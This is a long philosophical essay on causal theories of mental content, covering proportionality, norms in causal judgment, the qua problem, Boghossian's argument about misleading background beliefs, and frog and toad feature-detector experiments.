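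Suppose that a Labrador in good light causes D. A poodle would also have caused D, so being a Labrador wasn't required, and a cat wouldn't have, so being an animal wasn't enough. The proportional cause therefore seems to be a dog. Prinz and Rupert both have trouble saying which of several nested kinds a thought is about, and this is a promising answer. At dusk, though, a fox would also have caused D, so being a dog wasn't required. Being a dog may not be enough either, since Ada might not recognise a dog of some very strange breed. Something like a doggish look is both required and enough.

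Yablo's test also compares only broader and narrower versions of the same cause. A dog, the daylight, a retinal pattern and a working brain aren't related in that way, so we can't use the test to choose among them. It may identify the best description of each link in the causal chain, but not which link D is about. The test can't distinguish dogs from undetached dog parts either, because we would have to imagine one without the other, which we can't do.

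James Woodward's *Causation in Biology* (2010) discusses two other features that make some causes seem more important than others. One is stability, the extent to which a causal relation would still hold if the background conditions changed. Dogs cause D only if there is enough light, nothing blocks the view and Ada is looking. Once the retinal pattern has formed, none of this matters. The daylight and the working brain score low on stability, because neither leads to D unless there is also a dog or something that looks like one. Stability therefore rules them out, but it ranks the retinal pattern above the dog, as the forward probabilities did.

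If we instead measure stability by asking what would have happened without each cause, the dog is a more stable cause of D than any single retinal pattern. Without that particular pattern, Ada might have heard barking, and D would have occurred anyway. Without the dog, there would have been no barking either. But the working brain is a more stable cause than the dog, since D could never occur without it, whereas a fox might have caused D if the dog had been absent. The collection of *all* the patterns and sounds that can lead to D is also at least as stable a cause as the dog.

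Woodward's other feature is specificity. A radio's on-off switch and its tuning dial both help to cause what we hear, but the dial is the more specific cause because each of its positions brings in a different station, while the switch only determines whether we hear anything. Ada's brain, her blood supply, the daylight and the Big Bang are more like the switch. The animal in front of her is more like the dial, because if we replace the dog with a cat or a horse, her thought changes to match.

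The retinal pattern is like a dial too. In 2015 Paul Griffiths and colleagues proposed measuring specificity by the mutual information between changes in a cause and changes in its effect. If Ada's retinal patterns vary only as they do when she looks at different animals, then by the theorem Roche and Sober used, her thoughts can't carry more information about the animals than about the patterns. Electrodes could also be highly specific if an experimenter had a different setting for each thought.

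Some ways of ranking causes don't depend on what anyone wants to know, at least once we have settled which changes to consider. They are good at ruling out causes that all of Ada's thoughts share, but none of them reliably ranks the dog above the retinal pattern.

### What people choose as the cause

Experiments support Putnam's claim that ordinary causal talk is selective. In a story that Joshua Knobe and Ben Fraser used in 2008, a receptionist in a philosophy department keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants may take them, but professors are supposed to buy their own. Both groups take them anyway. Professor Smith and an assistant each take a pen, and later the receptionist has none left when she needs to write down an important message. Each participant rated one of two statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The statement that Professor Smith caused the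 problem averaged 5.2, and the same statement about the assistant averaged 2.8. Since both of them took a pen, the rule seems to have made the difference.

Professor Smith is also to blame, so the participants may have been judging blame rather than causation. Hitchcock and Knobe tested this in a study of 3,422 people, including 327 who were philosophy professors or had doctorates in philosophy. They used two stories in which someone or something violates a norm but nobody is to blame for the outcome.

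In one story, a hospital patient can receive a drug only if a pharmacist and a doctor both sign for it. The doctor signs against hospital policy, and the patient recovers. Participants gave an average rating of 3.9 to the statement that the doctor's decision caused the recovery, and 2.5 to the same statement about the pharmacist's. In the other story, a machine short-circuits if a red wire and a black wire touch the battery at the same time, and only the black wire is supposed to touch it. The averages were 4.9 for the red wire and 2.7 for the black one. The philosophers showed the same pattern. The doctor's rating is slightly below the middle of the scale, however, so on average people slightly disagreed that his decision caused the recovery, though less than they did for the pharmacist's.

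Hitchcock and Knobe think that norms affect which alternatives people imagine. They cite a study by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky in which people read about a Mr Jones, who is killed by a reckless driver on his way home. When the story said he had left work early that day, people tended to think "if only he had left at his usual time". When it said he had taken an unusual route, they tended to think "if only he had gone the usual way". Hitchcock and Knobe argue that this habit is useful because it draws attention to the factors most worth changing. To prevent another shortage of pens, it makes more sense to stop the professors from taking them than to stop the assistants, who are allowed to.

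A project published in 2018 repeated 40 studies in experimental philosophy, and the teams judged 31 replications successful. FORRT's *Estimating the Reproducibility of Experimental Philosophy* lists *Cause and Norm* among the studies chosen, but the overall rate doesn't show whether any particular study replicated. Later experimenters used videos instead of stories and asked about outcomes that hadn't happened yet, and people still more often chose the factor that violated a norm.

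Researchers agree less about the explanation. Some have found that breaking even a silly rule makes someone seem more of a cause, and they conclude that the effect comes from a bias towards blame. Silly rules are a problem for Hitchcock and Knobe, because it is hard to see why someone who breaks one would be the best person to stop. But a bias towards blame doesn't easily explain the red wire, so both effects may be real.

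### Does causation depend on norms?

Some philosophers have built norms into their theories of causation, partly because of experiments like these. McDonald, in *Norms in Actual Causation*, argues that they have moved too quickly from how people judge causes to what causes are. We also ordinarily think that causes would have had their effects even if humans had never evolved, and a theory that makes causation depend on human conventions is inconsistent with that belief.

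McDonald proposes that a causal relation always holds relative to a range of possibilities. The professor's action makes the difference compared with a situation in which only the assistant takes a pen, and the assistant's action makes the difference compared with one in which only the professor does. Both relations exist in the world, and norms merely lead us to pay attention to one of them.

Hitchcock and Knobe also allow for causal facts that don't depend on norms. They distinguish a situation's causal structure, the full pattern of what depends on what, from the judgment that a particular factor was the actual cause. They accept that causal structure doesn't favour any one factor. A theorist of content could try to use only that structure.

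But some theories also depend on what actually produced a token. In Hitchcock and Knobe's example, an assassin poisons a drink, and a backup would have done it if the assassin hadn't. The assassin caused the death even though the victim would have died anyway. Similarly, suppose a dog causes D, but a fox behind a hedge would have caused it if the dog hadn't come along. Rupert's tallies and Prinz's founding causes have to include the dog and not the fox. A natural explanation is that the dog caused D because light from the dog reached Ada's eye, and whether the light reached her eye doesn't depend on any norm.

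McDonald defends the reality of causal relations but doesn't say which range of possibilities matters for content. The way people usually pick out a cause wouldn't settle this correctly even if we could use it. If we ask what made Ada think there was a dog when she saw the fox, many people would probably mention the bad light because it was unusual, but nobody thinks her thought was about the light. We usually look for "the cause" of a thought to explain it or to prevent a mistake, which is different from finding out what the thought is about.

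### "Just more theory"

Putnam had an earlier objection to causal accounts of reference that would apply even if causation had nothing to do with interests. It relies on the kind of reassignment that was a problem for Lewis's account of interpretation. For example, we could reassign "Nana", the name of a cat, to a dog called Fido, and "cat" to dogs. The causal theorist says that "cat" refers to cats because cats stand in the right causal relation to the word. Putnam replied, as he did about natural properties, that this was just more theory, since we could reassign the referent of "causes" too.

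In 1983 Devitt argued, much like Lewis, that the causal relation itself fixes the reference of "cat", whether or not anyone has a theory about that relation. On this view, what "causes" refers to also depends on how that word is causally related to the world. Similarly, reinterpreting the word "rope" in a harbour master's log wouldn't set a boat adrift, because the rope itself holds the boat at its mooring.

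Putnam accused his critics of begging the question, and Ernest Sosa called the dispute an impasse. Devitt disagrees because he thinks Putnam merely repeated his dismissal. Devitt seems to be right, because Putnam's reply treats the theorist's claim as one more sentence that needs an interpretation, whereas the theorist's point is that reference doesn't depend on that sentence.

In a later argument, Putnam defined a property, being a cat\*, which in the actual world belongs to cherries, and another, being a mat\*, which belongs to trees. He chose the definitions so that "A cat is on a mat" and "A cat\* is on a mat\*" are true in exactly the same possible situations. He inferred that the two sentences describe the same event, so nothing could be causally connected to one without being connected to the other. Devitt finds this hard to accept. He says that even if the events were the same, it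 wouldn't follow that cats and cherries have the same effects, and the causal theory is about what cats do.

But Devitt came to think his own answer was incomplete. The word "cat" has some causal relation to a great many things, including dogs. A theorist could therefore describe a complicated causal relation that matches "cat" with dogs, and we would need a reason to count the ordinary relation, rather than this one, as reference.

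Devitt's reason is that reference helps to explain what people think and do. Suppose a woman sees a cat, Nana, thinks "I love that cat", and strokes her. If the thought is about a cat, its content helps to explain both why seeing Nana produced the thought and why the woman stroked her, but the content would explain neither if we took the thought to be about dogs.

This is a good reason to reject wild reassignments, but it helps less against rivals closer to the ordinary referent. The woman's action makes almost as much sense if her thought is about a mammal, or about the present stage of Nana's life. Devitt calls this the qua-problem. A theory must explain what makes "Nana" refer to the whole cat and not to a part or stage of her, and "cat" to cats and not to felines or mammals. He doubts that theories based on a word's causal history can do this on their own.

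## Can the conditions for correct thought be stated without mentioning thought?

Papic's *The Persistence of Indeterminacy* traces the name "qua problem" to Kim Sterelny in 1983. "Qua" is Latin for "as". If Ada's mother points at Fido and says "dog", the word has to attach to him *as* a dog and not as an animal or a pet. Sterelny and Devitt later concluded that whoever introduces a word must already think of the sample in some general way, for example as an animal. The encounter with Fido then fixes what the word refers to only with the help of a description in the speaker's mind.

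A theory of what words mean can appeal to how a speaker thinks of things, because it can take thoughts for granted, but the same appeal in a theory of thought starts a regress. If Ada's representation D is about dogs only because she thinks of Fido as an animal, we have to ask what makes her representation of animals about animals. The regress would stop at any representation that got its content from causes alone. Some philosophers doubt that there are any, because what a thing makes us think seems always to depend on our other beliefs.

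### Boghossian's argument

Paul Boghossian turned this doubt into a general argument. In *The Rule-Following Considerations* (1989), Boghossian used it against theories that define content by what people would think in ideal conditions, and in 1991 he extended it to Fodor. Barry Loewer had published a version in 1987. The 1991 argument goes roughly like this:

1. To say which cause fixes a symbol's content, a causal theorist needs a type 1 situation, in which only the thing the symbol refers to can cause it.
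2. Fodor's theory of asymmetric dependence needs such a situation too.
3. Almost anything can cause almost any thought in someone with suitable background beliefs.
4. A type 1 situation must therefore exclude every set of beliefs that would let the wrong thing cause the symbol.
5. There is no end to these sets of beliefs, and we can identify them only by their content.

So nobody can describe a type 1 situation in naturalistic terms.

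The claim about background beliefs concerns how people come to believe things. Boghossian distinguished it from the more controversial doctrine that the content of a belief depends on the thinker's other beliefs. Fodor rejected that doctrine, but he needed the claim about how beliefs arise because he had used it to deny that D means a list of retinal patterns. Boghossian replied that if almost any pattern could make a suitably informed person think of dogs, almost any animal could too.

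Suppose Ada looks over a gate at a horse. The light is good, the horse is ten metres away, and her eyes and brain are working normally. But a neighbour has told her that a film company keeps cows disguised as horses in that field, so she thinks *cow*. If he had told her that the company keeps horses disguised as cows there, an ordinary cow would have made her think *horse*. A type 1 situation for her representation of horses has to rule out the second mistake.

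Good light and healthy eyes don't rule out this kind of mistake. A theorist could add that Ada has no false beliefs about the field, but that condition mentions beliefs, falsity and what the beliefs are about. The condition also isn't enough. Suppose nine of the ten cow-like animals in the field really are disguised horses, and Ada knows this. The tenth animal, a cow, makes her think *horse*, although none of the beliefs that led her to think so is false.

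Ada has to token her representation of horses even to think that an animal is *not* a horse. In his 1989 version, Boghossian therefore counted only tokens that occur when someone judges that a thing of the kind represented is present. He was willing to grant that a theorist could say in naturalistic terms which states are beliefs, but he objected that the theorist also has to say which beliefs they are.

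### Does Fodor need a type 1 situation?

Fodor's theory doesn't mention special circumstances, so it seems to escape the argument, but his revised version requires a nearby world in which only dogs cause D. Boghossian argued that no weaker requirement would work. Suppose dogs are never the only cause of D, because foxes also cause it in some nearby worlds and stuffed dogs also cause it in the others. The other causes might then depend on dogs, or on dogs together with one of those other causes, and nothing would settle which.

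Fodor accepted this, but pointed out that some of our actual psychological laws fail in worlds where only dogs cause D, whereas earlier theorists had looked for situations that the laws allow. Boghossian granted this but said it made no difference to his objection.

A more important difference between Fodor and the earlier theorists is that Fodor doesn't have to list the misleading beliefs. Boghossian describes Fodor's type 1 situation as the closest world in which the symbol has only one sort of cause, and this description doesn't mention beliefs. If a rumour about disguises lets cows cause Ada's representation of horses, that representation has more than one sort of cause, so her world is not a type 1 situation. Fodor's definition is therefore not circular, as long as "closest" doesn't presuppose content. But he still has to show that the one remaining cause is the right one.

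Boghossian tested this with water and its imaginary lookalike, XYZ. Fodor had argued that a world in which only water causes our "water" thoughts is closer to ours than one in which only XYZ does. In either world, we would have to be able to tell the liquids apart, but in the XYZ world we would also have to lose our disposition to use "water" only for the same kind of stuff as our local samples.

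But one liquid might be much easier to recognise than the other. Suppose a slight change to the tissue in our noses would let us smell XYZ, while recognising water without fail would require large changes in us and in our surroundings. The XYZ world might then be physically closer, even though our intentions would be different there. We could still count the water world as closer by giving a change of intention enough weight, but a naturalist can't give it extra weight *because* it is a change of intention. Fodor answered that he could include this change without describing it as a change of intention. That keeps the word "intention" out of the theory, but it doesn't explain why a small physical change should outweigh a large one.

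### Detecting dogs without a theory of dogs

Cummins argued that people can detect dogs only if they already have a theory of dogs. This is a problem for a theorist who can't say which beliefs to exclude and so tries to exclude them all. Ada's senses respond to light, sound and pressure. To detect a dog from these, she has to know something about how dogs look, sound and move, and that knowledge has content. If D can't respond to dogs without this knowledge, it is hard to see how D could first get its content from responding to dogs.

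If we take away all of Ada's beliefs, dogs may no longer cause D, but if we leave her some, we have to say which.

Rupert answered Cummins by considering how a new mental term forms. He argued that a term can emerge from a child's dealings with a kind of thing before she has a theory that contains it. Dogs might gradually shape a state in Ada's brain until it responded to them. She could acquire beliefs about dogs later, and use those beliefs to recognise dogs in fog or by their footprints. The wiring that leads from a retinal pattern to D may serve the same function as a theory, but we can describe it as wiring. Fodor could also say that only the link between dogs and D matters, whatever maintains it.

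This is a good answer for a child's first concepts but less convincing for concepts like *proton*. A causal theorist might say that people build such concepts out of simpler ones, but the theory would then cover fewer thoughts.

### Kripke on ideal conditions

Saul Kripke raised a similar problem about ideal conditions in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). He was setting out Wittgenstein's argument as it struck him, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Rule-Following and Intentionality* point out that he didn't endorse it. Suppose we say that someone means addition by "+" if she is disposed to reply with the sum of any two numbers. Nobody has that disposition, because some numbers are so long that a person would die before she finished reading them.

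People also make systematic mistakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* describes Smith, who always forgets to carry and says that 19 plus 19 is 28. If his dispositions fix what he means, he means some function other than addition, and his answer is correct.

Ideal conditions can't be defined simply as rest and quiet, because someone like Smith may forget to carry even when he is well rested and free from distractions. For the very long numbers, Kripke imagined giving a person extra brain matter and a much longer life, but nobody knows what would happen, and the person might go mad. Kripke thought that we expect correct answers only because we imagine someone who has been given the means to carry out her intentions about those numbers, and an intention to add already has content.

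In 1989 Boghossian thought this was too quick. Nobody can say everything that would be true if there were ideal gases, but we still know how their volume would vary with pressure. He also saw that some idealisations are illegitimate. A tortoise doesn't have the ability to overtake a hare just because it *would* do so if it were much bigger and faster. In *Is (Determinate) Meaning a Naturalistic Phenomenon?*, Boghossian (2015) explained the difference. We may change a person's circumstances, but must keep her mental powers more or less as they are. So a theorist may ask what Ada would think about the fox in better light, but perhaps not what she would think if she could see through any disguise.

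Another option is to count Ada's thought as correct if it agrees with what the rest of her village would say, which we might be able to state without mentioning anyone's beliefs. But a disguise that fools Ada will probably fool her neighbours too. Boghossian made this point with a cow that looks like a horse on a dark night. If it can fool him, it can fool 17,000 people just like him, and then the word "horse" would mean *horse or cow*. The theorist also has to exclude people who agree only because they have conspired to, and it is hard to say what a conspiracy is without mentioning intentions.

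### Circular definition and circular discovery

Alexander Miller tried to strengthen Boghossian's case in 1997, but by 2003 he thought it failed. He distinguished three objections in Boghossian's work, which he called the circularity, open-endedness and certification objections, and rejected all of them. He concluded that we have to assess each theory that appeals to ideal conditions on its own merits.

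According to the circularity objection, a theorist who wants to exclude misleading beliefs has to say what it takes to have a belief with a certain content. Boghossian argued that anyone who could say this would already have a theory of content and wouldn't need another. This is a fair objection to a definition that includes the phrase "no misleading beliefs". But a condition can exclude things without mentioning them. For example, the condition that a room has no oxygen excludes burning candles, bonfires and lit cigarettes. In the same way, a physical description of Ada's brain and surroundings might in principle exclude every misleading belief.

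We would probably have to use what we know about Ada's beliefs to find such a description, but that wouldn't make it circular. Doctors found the measles virus by studying patients they already believed had measles, and we can still describe the virus without mentioning the disease. In the same way, we can use the fact that D means *dog* to look for the relation that makes it mean *dog*, as long as the final definition doesn't mention what D means. Everyone who tests a theory of content against examples uses known meanings in this way.

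We know why fires need oxygen, but we don't know of any physical feature that all misleading beliefs have and other beliefs lack, and it would be surprising if there were one. Ada's trust in her neighbour misleads her when he repeats a false rumour and helps her when he tells her the truth, yet it may be the same brain state both times. A theorist could still list all the combinations of brain states and surroundings that would mislead her about horses. The list wouldn't mention thought, but if its items had nothing else in common, it wouldn't explain why her thoughts are about horses.

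The open-endedness objection is that such a list could never be complete. Podlaskowski (2010), in *Reconciling semantic dispositionalism with semantic holism*, reports McManus's (2000) reply that any claim that holds only "other things being equal" has an open-ended list of exceptions. A seed will grow if we water it, unless there is a frost, or a slug eats the shoot, or a child digs it up. We don't give up botany just because nobody can finish the list. This seems right, although a botanist can at least say that every exception damages the seedling or deprives it of something it needs. If all we can say about Ada's misleading beliefs is that they mislead her, the objection becomes one about circularity again.

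Podlaskowski's own reply is that content comes from a whole network of dispositions, including dispositions to draw inferences, rather than from a single disposition to apply a symbol. For example, Ada might be disposed to conclude that magpies are nearby when she finds magpie droppings. Because her dispositions are connected, we can explain how one belief leads to another without mentioning the content of either.

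But Podlaskowski takes Boghossian to rely on semantic holism, the doctrine that a belief's content depends on its relations to other contents, and Boghossian had said he wasn't assuming it. Podlaskowski still requires the dispositions to operate "under appropriate conditions". Ada's disposition to infer *disguised horse* from what her neighbour said is part of the network too, so we still need to know which dispositions fix content and which lead to mistakes.

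David Lewis's work suggests a related way out. We could list all the claims of ordinary psychology about beliefs, desires and their causes, and replace the mental terms with variables. A belief about horses would be whatever state had the right place in the resulting pattern. This would define all the mental terms at once, so the definitions would no longer refer back to one another. It would also deal with a regress in which beliefs about horses depend on beliefs about disguises, and those on beliefs about horses. In 1997 Miller argued that open-endedness returns, because the list of claims would have no end either.

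According to the certification objection, even if a theorist found a type 1 situation, nobody could know that it was one. To know that the situation excludes a certain belief, we would have to know which physical facts that belief requires. Causal theories usually offer only sufficient conditions for content, and these don't tell us what a belief requires. Even if a theory did tell us, we would have infinitely many beliefs to check. Boghossian concluded that there was no point in developing such theories.

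That conclusion is too strong. We accept general claims in science without checking every instance, and a theory that gave the right content for many thoughts in many people would have evidence in its favour. The theory could also be true even if no one could prove it.

For perception, we may even be able to exclude all misleading beliefs at once. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal even to someone who has measured them and believes they are equal. If belief also has no effect on some early stages of vision, a physiologist could describe states that receive no signals from the parts of the brain involved in belief. The neighbour's story affects what Ada concludes about the horse, but perhaps not what those early stages register. The theorist could then describe suitable conditions for these states without mentioning beliefs. But the states may represent only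 a horsey look, as on Neander's theory of perception, and we would still have to explain how Ada thinks about horses.

Miller himself still used open-endedness against a particular proposal. In 2020 Jared Warren suggested that a person means addition if she is stably disposed to reply with the sum in the overwhelming majority of normal situations. A situation is normal if nothing such as drink, exhaustion or mind-altering chemicals interferes with her general thinking. As she answers more questions, the ratio of wrong answers to right ones must tend towards zero. Miller and Olivia Sultanescu, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on rule-following, object that she might mean some other function and be answering incorrectly. They ask how Warren could exclude infinitely many such functions without saying that she means addition.

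Warren doesn't need to rule out other functions one by one. If meaning addition just is having the disposition, then nobody who has it means something else. To show that he is wrong, a critic needs an independent reason to think that someone with the disposition could mean a different function. Warren's conditions are less promising for Ada's thoughts about horses. She was clear-headed when she looked over the gate, and her thoughts about horses can depend on what the neighbours have said, whereas adding two numbers usually doesn't.

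### Which restrictions face the objection?

The objection is most serious for theories that fix content by what would happen in normal conditions. If such a theory explicitly excludes misleading beliefs, its definition is circular. If it mentions only light, distance and health, the wrong animal could still cause the thought. Dretske's learning period faces the same problem if, as Boghossian assumes, the conditions in which a person acquires a symbol are meant to prevent her from misapplying it. A small child has fewer beliefs to mislead her, but an older brother can tell her about disguised cows before she has finished learning what a horse is.

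Rupert doesn't need a situation in which mistakes are impossible, because his success rates allow for error. One afternoon by the gate would make almost no difference to what Ada's representation of horses refers to. A lifelong mistake is a bigger problem. Suppose Ada grew up believing that every horse in the county was a cow in disguise. Horses might then cause *cow* thoughts about as often as cows did. The success rates would be roughly equal, so her representation of cows would refer to both animals, and she would never have been wrong. Rupert could reply that his principle applies mainly to terms children acquire before they know anything about disguises. This is consistent with his answer to Cummins, but it leaves out most of the concepts adults use.

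Boghossian also used his argument against theories of biological function. He said that misleading beliefs can occur even when all our cognitive mechanisms are working properly. That is true, and it counts against a theory on which a state means whatever causes it when those mechanisms work properly. But in 1989 he declined to say whether Millikan's theory was of this kind, and it doesn't appear to be. Millikan looks at what explained past successes, so if a rumour about disguises led to a failure, that occasion doesn't contribute to the content. She has to choose among several conditions for success, but that doesn't require a list of misleading beliefs.

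The qua problem causes more trouble for theories like Prinz's, on which a founding event fixes content. A theorist can stop the regress of descriptions by starting with representations that get their content in another way, perhaps from success rates or biological functions. Founding events then can't be the basic source of content, but they could still explain how later concepts build on earlier ones.

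### Boghossian's weaker conclusion

In 1989 Boghossian argued that no theory based on dispositions could reduce content to natural facts. In 2015 he defended the weaker conclusion that either natural facts don't fix what we mean or what we mean is indeterminate between several candidates. He based his main argument on Kripke's point about very large numbers, and mentioned his argument about background beliefs only in a footnote.

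We can define a function that gives the same results as addition for all the numbers a human could process, but gives 5 for larger ones. All our dispositions fit this function as well as they fit addition. One might reply that our brains follow a procedure for adding, and only their limited size and lifespan stop them from continuing. Boghossian asks what makes it a procedure for adding, and uses an example from Edward Stabler to show why this is hard to answer.

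Suppose a wire passes on every electrical pulse it receives. If the number of pulses represents a number, the wire seems to compute the function that returns each number unchanged. After the fifty-seventh pulse, it stops conducting. We would normally say that it has broken, but we could also say that it computes a function that returns every number below 58 unchanged and returns 0 for the rest. On that view, a wire that kept conducting would be malfunctioning. Which description is right depends on what counts as normal operation, and Boghossian holds that this depends at least partly on the designer's intentions. Nobody designed our brains, and natural selection can hardly have favoured one way over another of handling numbers that no human could reach.

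Boghossian claims that there are too few natural facts to decide between addition and its rivals, not that the definition of content must be circular. Lewis could reply that addition is the more natural function, but Boghossian doubts that one notion of naturalness could apply both to functions and to properties like being a dog.

Boghossian left open whether the argument extends to words like "dog" and "green", but he warned that "dog" applies to all possible dogs, not just the finite number of actual ones. An example he gave in 1991 suggests what a rival might look like in such cases. He imagined a substance, ABC, that is chemically different from water but behaves differently only in gravity too strong for any human to survive. In his example, traces of ABC are present in our lakes and sometimes cause "water" thoughts.

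Boghossian thinks that "water" still doesn't apply to ABC, just as "gold" doesn't apply to the iron pyrites that people sometimes find with gold. But under any conditions that people could survive, ABC would cause those thoughts if water did. Rupert's success rates for the two substances would presumably be about the same, so "water" would refer to both. A causal theorist might accept this result, because nobody could notice that they had mistaken ABC for water. A similar result for foxes would be much harder to accept, because Ada can see that the animal is a fox as soon as it walks under a street lamp.

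## How precise must content be? Frogs, toads and the chain of causes

Ada can find out that the animal she took for a dog was a fox. It is harder to say whether a frog that snaps at a passing lead pellet has made a mistake. The frog is wrong if the brain state that triggers the snap means *fly*, but not if it means *small dark moving thing*. Bergman counts both as plausible contents for the state, along with *food*, and says that people commonly expect a naturalistic theory to assign just one.

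Examples like this have done causal theories a lot of harm. According to *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, the problem is one of the main reasons people have come to think the whole naturalistic project may fail. Frogs and toads are also useful for testing theories, because experimenters can control what the animal sees and record how its cells respond.

### Bug detectors and worm detectors

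A frog will leap at almost any small thing that moves like an insect, but it will starve among insects that don't move. In *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain*, Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues (1959) tested the idea that the eye detects patterns that matter to the frog, instead of sending the brain a copy of the light that reaches the eye. They placed a frog in front of the inner surface of an aluminium hemisphere and moved small shapes across it with a magnet held behind the hemisphere. As they did so, an electrode recorded from single fibres in the optic nerve, or from their endings in the tectum, the visual part of a frog's brain.

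Some fibres responded to sharp edges, some to moving edges and some to dimming. Others, the convexity detectors, responded to small dark objects with curved or pointed outlines. One fibre that covered about 7° of the visual field didn't respond when a dark square 8° wide entered edge first, but responded well when the square entered corner first. The experimenters also waved a colour photograph of flowers and grass in front of the eye and got no response. The fibre responded strongly when they moved a fly-sized object across the photograph, but not when they fixed the object to the photograph and moved both together.

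Lettvin and colleagues were tempted to call these fibres "bug perceivers". But in these tests the fibres responded to squares and spots, and the researchers' own rule was to name whatever quality excites a fibre most. By that rule, "small dark thing moving against its background" is at least as good a name. Someone who prefers "bug" is also considering what the response is good for.

Common toads make a finer distinction. Ewert, Borchers and v. Wietersheim (1978), in *Question of Prey Feature Detectors*, moved black stripes across a white background. Each stripe started as a 2.5 mm square, which they lengthened up to ten times. They counted how often each of 20 toads turned towards the stripe, which is the first step in catching prey and normally leads to a snap. Toads readily turned towards a long stripe that moved along its length, as a worm does. When the same stripe moved crosswise, they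 turned less often the longer it was.

The team then compared this behaviour with recordings from six classes of cell in the retina and brain. For stripes moving lengthwise, all six classes followed the toads' behaviour closely, with correlations of 0.9. For stripes moving crosswise, the correlation was 0.8 for one class of retinal cell and between 0.2 and 0.5 for four other classes. Only the T5(2) cells, which are in the tectum, reached 0.9 for both. The sample included only 18 T5(2) cells, and the recordings came from paralysed toads, so the behaviour and the cell responses were measured in separate experiments.

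Even T5(2) cells are not strictly worm detectors, because they also fire at an intermediate rate for squares. Ewert and colleagues found no cell that responded to only one shape. They suggested that a T5(2) cell's firing rate roughly reflects the probability that something is prey. Philosophers usually simplify the data by translating the cell's activity as a flat statement, such as "there is a worm".

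### Which content do the experiments support?

Different restrictions on the causes of T5(2) activity lead to different contents, and only some of those contents imply that a toad is wrong when it snaps at a moving strip of cardboard.

| Proposed content | How a theory could reach it | Is the toad wrong about the cardboard? |
|---|---|---|
| worm | Rupert's success rates, if worms have the highest rate of any natural kind | yes |
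| food | Millikan's condition for successful use | yes |
| small, long thing moving lengthwise | Neander's response functions | no |
| worm-shaped retinal pattern | Usher's comparison of forward probabilities | no |

The recordings give the least support to *worm*. Rupert could ignore the cardboard, because cardboard strips are not a natural kind, but he couldn't ignore other prey. If some species of centipede looked more like the ideal stripe than worms do, it would have the higher success rate, and the state would refer to centipedes. A toad that had eaten worms all its life would then have been wrong every time, which would be strange.

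To choose between *food* and the moving shape, Neander asked which property of a worm makes the cells fire. Balthazar sets out Neander's test in *Distal Content in Informational Teleosemantics*. When an event causes an effect, it does so because of property D rather than property Q if it would still have caused the effect with D but without Q, and would not have caused it with Q but without D. Cardboard with the right shape and movement makes T5(2) cells fire, while food with the wrong shape or movement doesn't. By this test, the cells fire because of the worm's shape and movement rather than its food value.

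Millikan can accept all of this, because her theory concerns the toad's success in feeding itself. The same test applied to that success favours neither property, because the meals that kept toads alive required both, just as the rabbits' survival depended on both the doggish look and the dog. The experiments show what the cells respond to, but they can't show whether content depends on that response or on the meal.

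Experiments on brain-damaged toads show how Neander's theory allows for error. The toad's pretectal region, which lies in front of the tectum, normally inhibits T5(2) cells. After experimenters damaged this region, the cells lost much of their preference for worm-like stripes, and the toads tried to catch things they would normally ignore. On Neander's theory, a toad with this damage makes an error when it lunges at a crosswise stripe, but a healthy toad is right even when the worm-like thing it lunges at is cardboard.

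Learning gives some support to the view that the toad's state means *food*. After an experimenter has repeatedly fed a toad mealworms by hand, the toad may come to treat the hand, and other large moving objects, as prey. If its state means *food*, the toad has learned a new sign of food. If the state means *small, long thing moving lengthwise*, either the toad now absurdly mistakes hands for such things or the content has changed. The first description seems better, because hands and worms don't look alike, but both have brought the toad food. However, this evidence only concerns toads with such a history, and most toads have never been fed by hand.

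### Magnetic bacteria

The worm is the toad's food, so the worm and the food are in the same place. Garson's *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?* distinguishes two questions. One is which property the toad represents the worm as having. The other, the distality problem, is why the toad's state is about the worm at all, rather than about the toad's own retina. Dretske discussed an especially simple case of the distality problem in 1986.

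Some bacteria in northern seas contain tiny magnets that line them up with the earth's magnetic field. The field there slopes down towards the north, so bacteria that follow it north swim down, away from the surface, where the oxygen would kill them. The magnet might represent the direction of the local magnetic field, of magnetic north, or of water with little oxygen.

Suppose someone holds a bar magnet above the bacteria and they swim up and die. If the magnet inside each bacterium represents only the direction of the local field, it has represented that correctly. If it represents the direction of magnetic north or of safe water, it has misrepresented that direction. Now suppose someone moves the bacteria to the southern hemisphere, where the field slopes upwards towards the north. They die there too, but their magnets do point to magnetic north, so the magnets are in error only if they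 represent the direction of safe water.

Natural selection seems to support the reading about safe water, because these bacteria survived by avoiding oxygen. But they avoided oxygen by following the magnetic field, so selection also favoured following the field. Dretske concluded that an organism with only one way of detecting something has "no clear and unambiguous capacity for misrepresentation".

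Neander accepted the same point about toads. A toad's visual system was selected for responding to worm-like things, and it does this by responding to light and to patterns on the retina, so it has the function of responding to all three. Her theory therefore needs a further rule to pick out one of them as the content.

Theories based on correlation have the opposite difficulty. They make content determinate but tend to select a cause that is too near. For example, a brain network that responds to faces probably correlates even better with activity in the thalamus, which passes visual signals on to the cortex. Artiga and Sebastián suggest that functions might help, since the network could still have the function of representing faces. But they add that if functions determine the content, it is unclear what correlation contributes. Functions also don't automatically pick out the right cause,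 as the example of the bacteria shows.

### Rules for choosing a link in the chain

Neander's rule uses an asymmetry between causes and their effects. A worm-shaped pattern on the retina carries information about worms, but a worm carries no information about the pattern, since the worm may be out of sight. If the visual system has the function of responding to both, and only one carries information about the other, the resulting visual state represents the one that the information is about. The state therefore represents the worm rather than the pattern on the retina.

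It is hard to know where to stop along the chain of causes. Schulte (2018), in *Perceiving the World Outside*, imagined insects that turn red whenever they eat potassium, and toads that need potassium and catch only the red insects. The red colour carries information about the potassium, and the toads' visual system was selected for responding to potassium-rich insects by responding to their colour. So Neander's rule implies that the toad's state means *potassium-rich*. But she held that perceptual states represent the visible surfaces of things, not their hidden properties, so she would have to give up either the rule or that view.

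Schulte's own solution starts from constancy mechanisms, which keep a perceptual response steady while the stimulation at the senses varies. A sheet of paper looks white in sunlight and in a dim room, although it sends far more light to the eye in sunlight. Burge appealed to such mechanisms to distinguish perceiving the world from registering stimulation, and Schulte makes them part of a causal theory. In his example, a toad's visual system responds the same way to a worm-like object 1 cm high whether the object's image on the retina is 2° or 32° high. (The object would be about 29 cm away in the first case and less than 2 cm away in the second.) No single retinal pattern is present every time, so the object is the only cause present in all the normal cases.

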